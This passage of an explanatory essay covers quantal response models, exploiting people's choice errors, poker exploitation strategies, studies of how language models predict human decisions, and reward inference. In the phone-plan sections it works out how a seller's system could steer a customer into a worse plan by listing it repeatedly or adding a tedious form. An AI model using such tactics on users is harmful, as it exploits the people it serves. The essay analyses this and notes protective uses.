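
Suppose the system lists plan B three times under slightly different names. The logit formula now gives the probability of picking one of the three as

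3e⁴ / (e⁵ + 3e⁴) = 3 / (e + 3) ≈ 0.52.

The system's average income rises to 3.62 and the person's loss to 1.05. With ten listings of B, the predicted share of B is 79%. By this formula, a seller could get nearly everyone to buy a bad plan by listing it enough times. A system on the person's side could list A repeatedly instead. Three listings of A would cut the predicted share of B from 27% to 11%.

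These predictions follow from a property of the formula called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Plan A is always e, or about 2.7, times as likely as any single listing of B, so each new listing takes some of A's share. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) describes a well-known objection that Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. A commuter is equally likely to take a train or a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, the formula gives each of the three a probability of one-third. More plausibly, the commuter still takes the train half the time and splits the other half between the buses. The nested logit model fixes this by grouping similar options, so the commuter first chooses between train and bus, and then between the two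 buses. If the three listings of plan B count as one group worth 8 points, their combined share stays at 27%, or 9% each.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking people to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, as short as the first and very similar to it. The logit formula predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. This group of 37 people was too small to show whether the extra routes had a small effect or none, but the result is hard to reconcile with the drop that the formula predicted.

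The good routes in this experiment were all equally short, so it doesn't show what happens when a seller repeats a worse option. That may depend on why people choose the worse option. Suppose 54% of customers click at random without reading and everyone else picks A. With one listing of each plan, 27% of customers end up with B, as in the original example. With three listings of B and one of A, the random clickers choose B three times out of four, so about 40% of customers end up with it. A system that has only observed choices from the two-plan list couldn't predict whether repeating B would leave its share at 27%, raise it to 40% or raise it to 52%, because all three outcomes are consistent with the 27% it observed.

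Treating duplicates as new options can also mislead a system about what people want. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) consider raters who choose the best of four answers to whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. One is a short answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and three are more informative answers from its successor, GPT-4. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the informative kind and pick among those three at random. Each informative answer then wins about 23% of the time, while the short one wins 30%. A reward model that fits the logit formula to these choices will score the short answer highest, although most raters like it less. Xu and colleagues found this reversal when they trained a reward model on sets of four answers. The usual practice of showing raters two answers at a time largely avoids it.

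### Who pays for an accurate prediction

In the 11–20 game, a player who predicts others well profits at the experimenters' expense. Against the choices that Arad and Rubinstein published, a request of n shekels earns n plus 20 times the share of people who asked for n + 1. The averages for the main requests are:

| Request | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 20.2 |
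| 18 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 16.2 |

The best reply, 17, also lowers the students' chances of a bonus. Against someone who always asks for 17, only those who ask for 16 win it, and few students asked for 16. A typical student would average 18.3 shekels against that player, compared with 19.4 against someone who plays the equilibrium mix. The predictor gains 2.7 shekels over equilibrium play and the student loses 1.1, so together they take home more of the experimenters' money. Similarly, with the phone plans, the system gains 1.34 points from listing B and the person loses 0.54. Nothing in either case obliges the winner to compensate the loser.

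In a zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, nobody can profit from a prediction without costing the opponent the same amount. Poker between two players is an example, and so is the coin game. Milec and colleagues use two measures to evaluate strategies in such games. Let v be the value of the game, the player's average result under perfect play, and let u(s, t) be what the player earns with strategy s against strategy t. Then

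gain(s) = u(s, q(s)) − v,

exploitability(s) = v − u(s, b(s)),

where q(s) is the opponent's quantal response to s and b(s) is the opponent's best response to s. Gain is how much the strategy wins from an opponent who errs in the predicted way. Exploitability is how much it loses if the opponent turns out to be perfectly rational. A Nash equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

The coin game illustrates the trade-off between the two measures, though it uses a fixed habit instead of a quantal response. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, always showing heads gains 20 cents a round but has an exploitability of one dollar. This strategy makes money on average only if the chance that the second player has switched to always showing tails is below one in six. Showing heads three-quarters of the time would halve both the gain and the exploitability.

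A quantal responder would be harder to beat in this game than someone with a fixed habit. If the first player favored heads, the second player would shift toward tails, imperfectly but in the right direction. The first player could then do no better than mix evenly, which gains nothing. To profit from a quantal responder, a player needs a game in which the opponent's errors are worth more to the player, and has to anticipate how those errors will change with the player's own strategy.

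### Anticipating errors and provoking them

Milec and colleagues define two ways for a perfectly rational player to deal with a quantal opponent, one who makes errors. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the rational player's strategy is a best response to the opponent's quantal response. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the rational player commits to the strategy that earns the most after the opponent responds to it. These two equilibria can lead to different strategies for the rational player, even though the corresponding equilibria for two perfectly rational players in a zero-sum game lead to the same ones.

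Suppose the system in the phone plan example can also make anyone who wants plan A fill in a tedious form. The form lowers the plan's worth to the person from 10 to 9, and running it reduces the system's payoff by 0.1 whichever plan the person picks. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the system treats the 27% error rate as given, so it doesn't use the form, which would only lower its payoff. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the system also counts the form's effect on the person's choice. With the form, A is only one point better than B, so the chance of picking B rises to 38%. The system uses the form because its average payoff rises from 2.34 to 1 + 5 × 0.3775 − 0.1 = 2.79, while the person's average falls from 9.46 to 8.62.

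The form is sludge, and it benefits the system only if the person makes errors. A perfectly rational person would fill it in and take plan A, and the system would lose 0.1 points. In game theory, using such a form is a strictly dominated action, because another action does better whatever the opponent does. When two rational players move at once, neither uses a strictly dominated action. Milec and colleagues show that a quantal Stackelberg player sometimes does, even in zero-sum games.

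A system that serves the person can use the same calculation to make them less likely to pick plan B. If it makes plan A one point better, perhaps by filling in the paperwork itself, the chance of picking B falls to 18%.

Provoking errors can also protect people, if the errors are an attacker's. Rahman and colleagues used quantal Stackelberg strategies to place their network decoys. They found that a more error-prone intruder isn't always easier to deal with, since a mistake can still land on a machine the defender cares about. The defender did very well against nearly random intruders, worst against those with a precision of about 0.5, and somewhat better than that against near-perfect ones.

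A player with a correct model of the opponent's errors can do worse than a player who ignores them. Milec and colleagues prove that, for any precision, there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash strategy earns less than the ordinary Nash strategy against the same quantal opponent. In their example, with λ = 1, the Nash strategy uses one of its two actions a sixth of the time and earns 1.6438 on average. The quantal Nash strategy uses that action 17.44% of the time and earns 1.6366. At 17.44%, both actions do equally well against the opponent's current error rates, so a player who treats those rates as fixed has no reason to switch. But the rates aren't fixed, and using the action slightly less would change them in the player's favor. The loss is tiny here, and quantal Nash play beat Nash play in most of the games that Milec and colleagues tried.

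### Finding the best exploit

Quantal Stackelberg strategies can be very hard to compute, which is why people sometimes settle for worse ones. Milec and colleagues show that finding one in a game with several moves and hidden information is NP-hard, even if the game is zero-sum. A fast method for every such game would therefore also solve a huge class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

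Milec and colleagues base their proof on the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The list 3, 5, 6, 8 can, since 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. For long lists with large numbers, no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns any such list into a game in which the rational player assigns each number to one of two groups and the quantal opponent then picks a group. The opponent pays out the sum of the chosen group, so it tends to pick the group with the smaller sum. The rational player earns the most when the sums are equal, because the opponent then has no smaller sum to prefer. A program that could always find the best strategy quickly could therefore solve the partition problem quickly.

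A quantal Nash equilibrium is also hard to find in general. Milec and colleagues prove that the task is PPAD-hard in two-player games that need not be zero-sum. This means it is at least as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in such games, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

These results offer people little protection, because they concern exact solutions to the hardest games. Finding the best exploit in the phone-plan example takes only simple arithmetic. In larger games, a seller or a poker program needs only a good enough strategy, which approximate methods can find. Milec and colleagues ran theirs on a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for point cards, that has almost 100 million possible histories.

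### The risk of exploiting an opponent

Milec and colleagues prefer restricted quantal response, which hedges against a mistaken model of the opponent. It computes a strategy against an imaginary opponent who sometimes plays a quantal response and otherwise a best response. In the Goofspiel test, they compared it with approximate Nash play and with a method that aims for quantal Nash equilibrium.

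| Strategy | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash equilibrium | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash method | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The restricted response won twice as much from the quantal opponent as Nash play did, but a perfectly rational opponent could have taken over 30 times as much from it as from Nash play. If every opponent is either exactly quantal or perfectly rational, these figures imply that the restricted response does better on average as long as fewer than about a quarter of opponents are perfectly rational. Real opponents would fall in between, and the quantal opponents here were simulated, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't show how much such a program would win from people.

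Poker researchers face this trade-off whenever they depart from equilibrium play, because a best response to a mistaken model of an opponent can be highly exploitable (*StratFormer*, 2026). *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes one way to limit the risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player in a repeated game can safely improve on equilibrium play by tracking the profit from an opponent's mistakes and risking no more than that amount.

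Recent work has improved the trade-off between exploiting an opponent's errors and becoming exploitable oneself. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) studied Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against one strongly flawed opponent, a strategy designed for an opponent who makes the predicted errors only half the time kept 46% of the gain from a full best response, with 6% of its exploitability. Tossing a coin before each hand to choose between equilibrium play and the full best response would also keep about half the gain, but would be far more exploitable. Li and Huang's program also calculates the worst average loss that each new strategy could suffer, and plays the strategy only if that loss is below a preset limit. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the program's winnings but can't push its average loss past the limit. Their opponents followed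 scripts, and the calculation was feasible because the games were small.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents. It learned to exploit weak play, including kinds absent from its training, without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. Playing equilibrium opponents is an easier test than exploitability, because they don't adapt to punish the agent's particular weaknesses.

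Unlike the opponents in all these games, the person choosing a phone plan can't strike back if the system's model of human error is wrong. If they turn out to be perfectly rational and take plan A, the system earns 1 point, the same as it would have earned without listing B. Listing B can therefore raise the system's income but can't lower it, however bad its model of the person is. The system has no reason to be as cautious as a poker program unless the customer can leave for another seller or someone else can penalize it.

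## Do language models know how people actually reason?

A language model may have to play against people, simulate a person, or predict what people will do, and each task calls for a different answer. In Nagel's guessing game, undergraduates tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and their first-round guesses averaged 36.7. To win against 17 of them, a model should guess about 24. To simulate one of them, it should give guesses that average about 37 and vary from run to run as the students' guesses did, so a model that always answers 24 simulates a student poorly even though it plays very well. To predict them, it should describe the full spread of their guesses.

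An assistant or a seller mostly needs to predict people's behavior, while social scientists who use language models in place of human subjects need to simulate it. A model's success at one is only weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

### Predicting how people gamble

Liu and colleagues directly tested how well five language models current in early 2024 predict people's choices. Their data covered 9,831 choices between two gambles, each faced by at least 15 people. In one version of the task, the model predicted what a participant would choose. In the second, it predicted the share of participants who would choose each gamble. In the third, it made the choice itself, as a participant would.

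The table shows results for the first version, when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Source of the choices | Correlation with choosing the higher expected value | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
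| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | 1 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but people did so much less consistently. Four of the five models still predicted people's choices better than the expected-value rule does, because the rule's correlation with those choices is only 0.48. The results were similar when the models predicted what share of people would choose each gamble or made the choices themselves. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants chose.

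Written reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. A model that reasoned first gave the same answer every time it saw a problem, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose alike. Without written reasoning, its answers varied more, as people's do, but the best explanation Liu and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo's answers in this case was that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

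### Why the mistake is easy to miss

Liu and colleagues also tested the inverse task, inferring what someone wants from what they choose. They borrowed an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each choice showed that the chooser liked a particular candy, X. For example, someone who takes X and gives up both A and B probably likes X more than someone who gives up only A.

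The standard way to calculate this is to assume that the chooser follows the logit formula, then apply Bayes' rule. Suppose each candy is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 points to the chooser, and precision is 1. Choosing X over A raises the probability that X is worth 2 points from 50% to 69%. Choosing X over A and B together raises it to 73%. In the original experiment, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with these calculations. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 in a harder version with electric shocks instead of candy.

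People treat others as more rational than they really are, and the models did the same, which makes the error hard for a human reviewer to catch. If a system concludes that a customer who overdraws by accident values the convenience of overdrafts, a reviewer who also assumes that people intend what they do will find the conclusion sensible. Only data on what the customer knew or would have preferred could correct both the system and the reviewer.

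Liu and colleagues therefore suggest separating two goals that developers tend to treat as one: matching how people behave and matching how people expect others to behave. They suspect that training on human ratings favors the second, because raters reward what they expect. They didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so their results don't show whether the models overestimate human rationality more than people do.

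### Playing the guessing game

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play the guessing game in 16 settings from earlier human experiments. Some settings varied the multiplier or replaced the average with the median or the maximum. Others varied the opponents, who were undergraduates, conference audiences, people with high or low scores on a test of reflective thinking, or people who were angry or sad. Each model answered 50 times per setting.

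The table gives average guesses in four settings with 18 players. The "best guess" column is 17pm / (18 − p), where m is the human average and p is the multiplier. This includes the player's own guess in the average.

| Opponents and multiplier | Human average | Best guess | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
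| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

All the models except Llama guessed below the human average, by 10 to 17 points in the first setting and 16 to 27 in the second. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate their opponents' sophistication. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* makes the stronger claim that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

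A player can lose this way. Against undergraduates whose guesses average 36.7, a player who follows the logic all the way to 0 misses the best guess by 24 points, as badly as someone who guesses 48. But the best guess is also below the human average, so a model overestimates people only when it guesses below the best guess. By that standard, the four models overestimated the game theorists, and Gemini badly overestimated the undergraduates in the second setting. With a multiplier of one-half, though, the four models' averages were all within four points of the best guess, and three of the models guessed too high against the economics students. Gemini's average of 13.4 in the first setting is nearly perfect, but its guesses had a standard deviation of 19.5, so many of them must have been far off.

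The instructions also mixed playing to win with simulating a student. The model had to choose a number in a game it could win, but the instructions also described it as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. The four models were clearly too sophisticated as simulated students in all four settings, and their record as players was mixed.

The two-player version shows a different weakness. With two players, the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so guessing 0 can never lose. Against economics students, the four models guessed between 21 and 26 on average. The models missed this strategy even though it requires no knowledge of people, but most human players miss it too.

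The models adjusted their guesses to descriptions of their opponents. With 24 players and a multiplier of two-thirds, Claude guessed 7 on average against people with high reflection scores and 42 against people with low ones. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the published version of the study replaced some of these models with newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reached the same conclusion. People seem to make a similar assumption about language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found that people choose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

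### Other games, other depths

The pattern reverses in the 11–20 money request game, where language models reasoned less deeply than people in a 2024 study by Yuan Gao and others, cited by Alekseenko and colleagues. So for models, as for people, depth of reasoning in one game is a poor guide to depth in another.

Models also did poorly in a more complicated contest. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. People took all top ten places, even when there were as many model entries as human ones. Many of the best entries put exactly 21 trips in several states, which beats the 20 per state of anyone who splits the trips evenly among five states. Deeper reasoning helped only when it reached the right level, and entrants who reasoned too little or too much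 did no better than those with primitive strategies.

How deeply a model reasons is hard to measure because, in many games, different depths of reasoning can lead to the same choice. Suppose two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if they claim more than ten in total. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player expects four and claims six again. A claim of six could then come from level 0 or level 2. A model may also recall the answers to famous games from its training data.

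*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents four games designed to avoid both problems. In one, five players sit in a ring and each requests a number up to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbor, or a bonus of 3 for exactly 7 more than the right neighbor. Starting from 20, the best requests at successive levels are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Each level has a different number, and a model can't find them all by always subtracting 3.

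The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on levels 1 to 10. In half of the experiment, the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other half, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action, from the worst model to the best.

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Only past choices shown |
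|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Demands on a shared pot | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models did well when they knew the opponent's depth of reasoning. They rarely miscalculated a best response, and their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps. Claude had the lowest score in every game, mainly because it tended to stop one step short. Inferring depth from past choices was much harder in three of the four games, even with the most consistent opponents in the study. Real opponents don't announce their depth, so having to infer it is closer to what a system faces when it deals with people.

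When the past choices came from a level-0 opponent, the models usually described that opponent's behavior correctly but then reasoned several steps too far anyway. This error matters particularly for dealing with people, because human players are mostly at the lowest few levels and a model that overthinks simple opponents could choose badly against them. However, the opponents were simulated, and nobody has shown that the same models make this error against real people.

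A model can also play games very well without much insight into people. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on newly generated games, mostly forms of poker. In the games small enough to check, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any available in equilibrium. The leading models stood out in games where the best action depends on how the deal unfolds, but reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off".

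### One answer where people give many

A simulation has to reproduce differences between people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the 2024 Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of settings, varying the model's size, the randomness of its answers, its numerical precision, whether it had been trained to follow instructions, and whether the prompt sounded cooperative or competitive.

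Human guesses in the guessing game form several clusters, but each model's guesses were concentrated at one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every level of randomness. This is the highest guess left after two rounds of ruling out senseless ones, but it reflects only a small part of what people do. More randomness generally spread a model's guesses around its most common answer, without producing the separate groups of shallow and deep thinkers found among people. Pooling different models and settings matched people better, raising a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human 0.200.

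The models also didn't adjust their play over time as people did. Teo used a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and can put some in a shared pot. Each token contributed gives every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains but the contributor loses. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo describes the models as playing one fixed level that they associate with a type of game. This may not hold for stronger models, since Teo cites a larger comparison in which leading models stop cooperating in the last round, as game theory predicts.

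Newer models' answers still vary less than people's. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares 20 models with human data and found that the spread of answers was 53% of the human spread for Claude Opus 5, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models won only 17% of the guessing-game sessions they played, although a win rate doesn't show whether they guessed too low or too high.

A model whose predictions vary too little from person to person can get the average right and still be a bad basis for decisions. If a quarter of customers will misread a contract, an assistant that treats every customer as typical will have no reason to warn any of them.

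### Are newer models becoming more human?

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found across several model families that models that reason before they answer tend to choose more rationally themselves. Without instructions about its goal, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, nearly always took the option with the higher expected value, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5. It weighted probabilities roughly as stated and showed little of people's tendency to feel losses more than equal gains.

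However, Qwen3-4B departed from rational choice by nearly always avoiding gambles with unknown odds, even when a gamble with known odds was worth no more. When asked to act afraid, it never gambled. Fear also makes people avoid gambles, but much less strongly.

Older results suggest that better models are not always more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions. In one pair, the first question gives a person $1,000 and a choice between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. The second gives the person $2,000 and a choice between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

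More advanced models answered such questions about preferences more like humans. Claude 2 matched the human majority on one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus matched it on four. On questions about judging probabilities and evidence, the more advanced models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. The questions are famous, so the models may have been repeating published answers, which were human responses for the preference questions and correct solutions for the others.

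A model that makes the same choice as a person may not be responding to the same things. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between cheaper and better versions of everyday products. The prompts presented the purchase either as a pleasure or as a practical errand. Like people, all 12 models were more likely to choose the better version when the purchase was presented as a pleasure, and on average they were more than twice as likely.

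According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people in a mood for pleasure pay more attention to quality and less to price. In the ten models where this could be measured, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both shifts. A jam company using a model that doesn't show both shifts could correctly predict that shoppers will buy the expensive jar as a treat, but misjudge how many will stop buying it when the price goes up. Sun and colleagues compared the models with the theory and earlier human studies and did not test new human participants, so the result depends on the theory being right about people.

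Part of the gap seems to come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after this stage, using a large collection of psychology experiments called Psych-201. Post-training consistently made the models' behavior less like people's. Each new generation of models was more human-like before post-training, but the loss from post-training was also growing. Edited text, which Liu and colleagues suspect is a cause, can't fully explain the gap, because the models also learned from it before post-training.

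### Teaching a model how people choose

One remedy is to put a theory of human behavior in the prompt. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, wrote prompts for GPT-4o that described people with different depths of strategic reasoning, known as level-k reasoning. They looked for the mixture of prompts whose answers best matched Arad and Rubinstein's data from the 11–20 game, and tested it on variants of the game. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types could match the human data in one variant but failed in others. The level-k prompts still worked across variants, and in four new games they cut the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without added instructions.

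For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people play. In the average game, the prompted model gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the plain model did, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. The theory predicted choices better as a prompt for the language model than as a formula by itself, perhaps because the language model can take account of details in a game's rules that the formula leaves out. Because the sample was random, the result should hold across the whole set, though that set contains only games related to the 11–20 game.

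Another remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in those experiments better than specialized psychological models did.

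Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found that a small model can predict people's choices almost as well as a much larger one. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 48%. Fine-tuning raised this to 59%, while a model more than 20 times as large reached only 60%. An accurate model of how people choose in familiar situations may therefore be cheap to build for anyone who has the data.

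Such models use the content of the experiments, although critics had suspected that they merely continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet hid what participants saw and what feedback they received, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

A language model can reason in writing without overestimating how rational people are. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), researchers trained a model to reason in writing about which gambles people would choose, and rewarded it for matching the proportion who actually chose each one. It predicted people's choices about as well as models trained in two other ways.

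Fine-tuning helps much less in unfamiliar situations. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments outside the training data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without fine-tuning gave people's choices a probability of about 42%, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models did better. A company with millions of records of customers' phone plan choices could probably train a good predictor of those choices, but if it started selling insurance, the same model might predict insurance choices worse than an ordinary language model would.

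## What goes wrong when a system misjudges how rational a person is?

When a system predicts what someone will do, the person's next choice shows whether the prediction was right. Reward inference (working out what a person wants from their behavior) has no such check, because nobody can observe wants directly. A system with a wrong model of how people behave can therefore misread a person for a long time without any sign of the error.

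### From a choice to a preference

The usual procedure starts with a list of possible accounts of what the person wants. For each account θ, the designer assumes that the person picks option c with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β × v(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × v(c′, θ)),

where v(c, θ) is how much c is worth to someone who wants θ, and the sum runs over every option the person could have picked. This is the quantal response formula, with β as the precision. After the person chooses, the system applies Bayes' rule:

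P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) × P(θ),

where P(θ) is the probability it gave to θ beforehand. It then acts on the accounts that come out most probable. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe how the same procedure can interpret demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. Only the list of options changes.

When a rater chooses between two chatbot answers, the formula becomes the one developers use to fit reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it without a β, which is the same as setting β = 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains where the formula comes from. A random disturbance is assumed to shift how good each answer looks to the rater, who picks the better-looking one. If the disturbances are independent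 and follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the rater's choices fit the formula exactly.

Real raters' errors are often less random. A rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. Collecting more ratings doesn't cancel out these errors, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to longer and more confident answers.

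### When one slip looks like a firm preference

Even if a person's errors are random, a system can misjudge how common they are. In the earlier phone-plan example, plan A was worth 2 points more to the customer than plan B, and at a precision of 0.5 the customer picked B by mistake 27% of the time. Suppose an assistant knows that one plan is worth 2 points more than the other but not which, and starts at 50% for each. The customer then slips and picks B. The assistant's probability that the customer prefers B becomes

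1 / (1 + exp(−2β)).

With the correct β of 0.5, that is 73%. With β = 1 it is 88%, and with β = 3 it is 99.8%.

Suppose the assistant signs the customer up for a plan as soon as it is 95% sure. If it assumes β = 3, it acts after a single choice and gets the plan wrong 27% of the time, although it estimates the risk at 0.2%. If it assumes β = 0.5, it waits until one plan is three choices ahead and gets it wrong less than 5% of the time. If it assumes β = 0.25, it waits until one plan is six choices ahead, which is slower than necessary, but it almost never picks the wrong plan.

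In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues show that this asymmetry is general. If a person never errs, their true preferences are among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the system assumes. If the person does err, the probability the system assigns to the mistaken choice, given their true preferences, shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low.

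Using one β for every choice can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose the customer picked A once from a clear price table, where their β is 2, and picked B twice from confusing advertisements, where it is 0.25. The choice from the table is much stronger evidence than the other two combined, and the correct probability that the customer prefers A is 95%. An assistant that assumes β = 1 throughout gives all three choices equal weight and calculates an 88% probability that the customer prefers B.

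Ghosal and colleagues tested this problem with seven people, who gave feedback about routes on a grid. They found it easy to compare two routes but hard to steer one themselves, because the controls were slippery. Estimating a separate β for each kind of feedback improved what the system inferred from the steering, but made little difference for the comparisons, where people rarely made mistakes. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

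Choices alone don't reveal β, because doubling β and halving all the values gives the same choice probabilities. To estimate β, the researchers had to tell people which goal to pursue and then count their errors.

### Errors that reveal more than perfect choices

β describes only how noisy a person's choices are. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied errors that have a direction, such as short-sightedness and optimism. They simulated the people, because checking an inference requires knowing what the person really wants.

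In one simulation, a person walks across a small grid of slippery ice with holes in it. A small prize is nearby, and a larger one is farther away, past a hole. A perfect planner takes a detour around the hole to the larger prize whether the small one is worth 1 point or nothing, so an observer learns nothing about the small prize. A short-sighted walker who plans five steps ahead goes for the small prize if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows how far ahead this walker plans can tell from the route whether the small prize has value.

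A walker who plans four steps ahead or fewer doesn't take the far prize into account. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice would believe the walker considered both prizes, and would wrongly conclude that the near one must be worth almost as much as the far one.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, and the system gave their true preferences a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The system, which knew how far ahead they planned, gave their true preferences a probability of about 50%.

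Random errors can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which one they prefer but not by how much. Someone with a precision of 0.5 picks the worse option 27% of the time when the gap is 2 points and 12% of the time when it is 4, so an observer can infer the size of the gap from how often they choose wrong.

In randomly generated tasks, Chan and colleagues found that nearly every type of error they simulated could improve inference at some strength, if the system knew the type and the strength. Many other strengths made inference worse, but these differences were small compared with the damage from wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. Knowing the type of error without its exact strength was often enough to avoid much of that damage. A system that knew a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness still did better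 than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice.

Part of the damage may come from overconfidence, because Chan and colleagues set β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted β to simulated people with similar biases. Fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted but not when the person was too optimistic, and the system often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. A lower β makes a system more cautious about its conclusions, but it doesn't correct for the direction of an error.

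### Which mismatches each assumption tolerates

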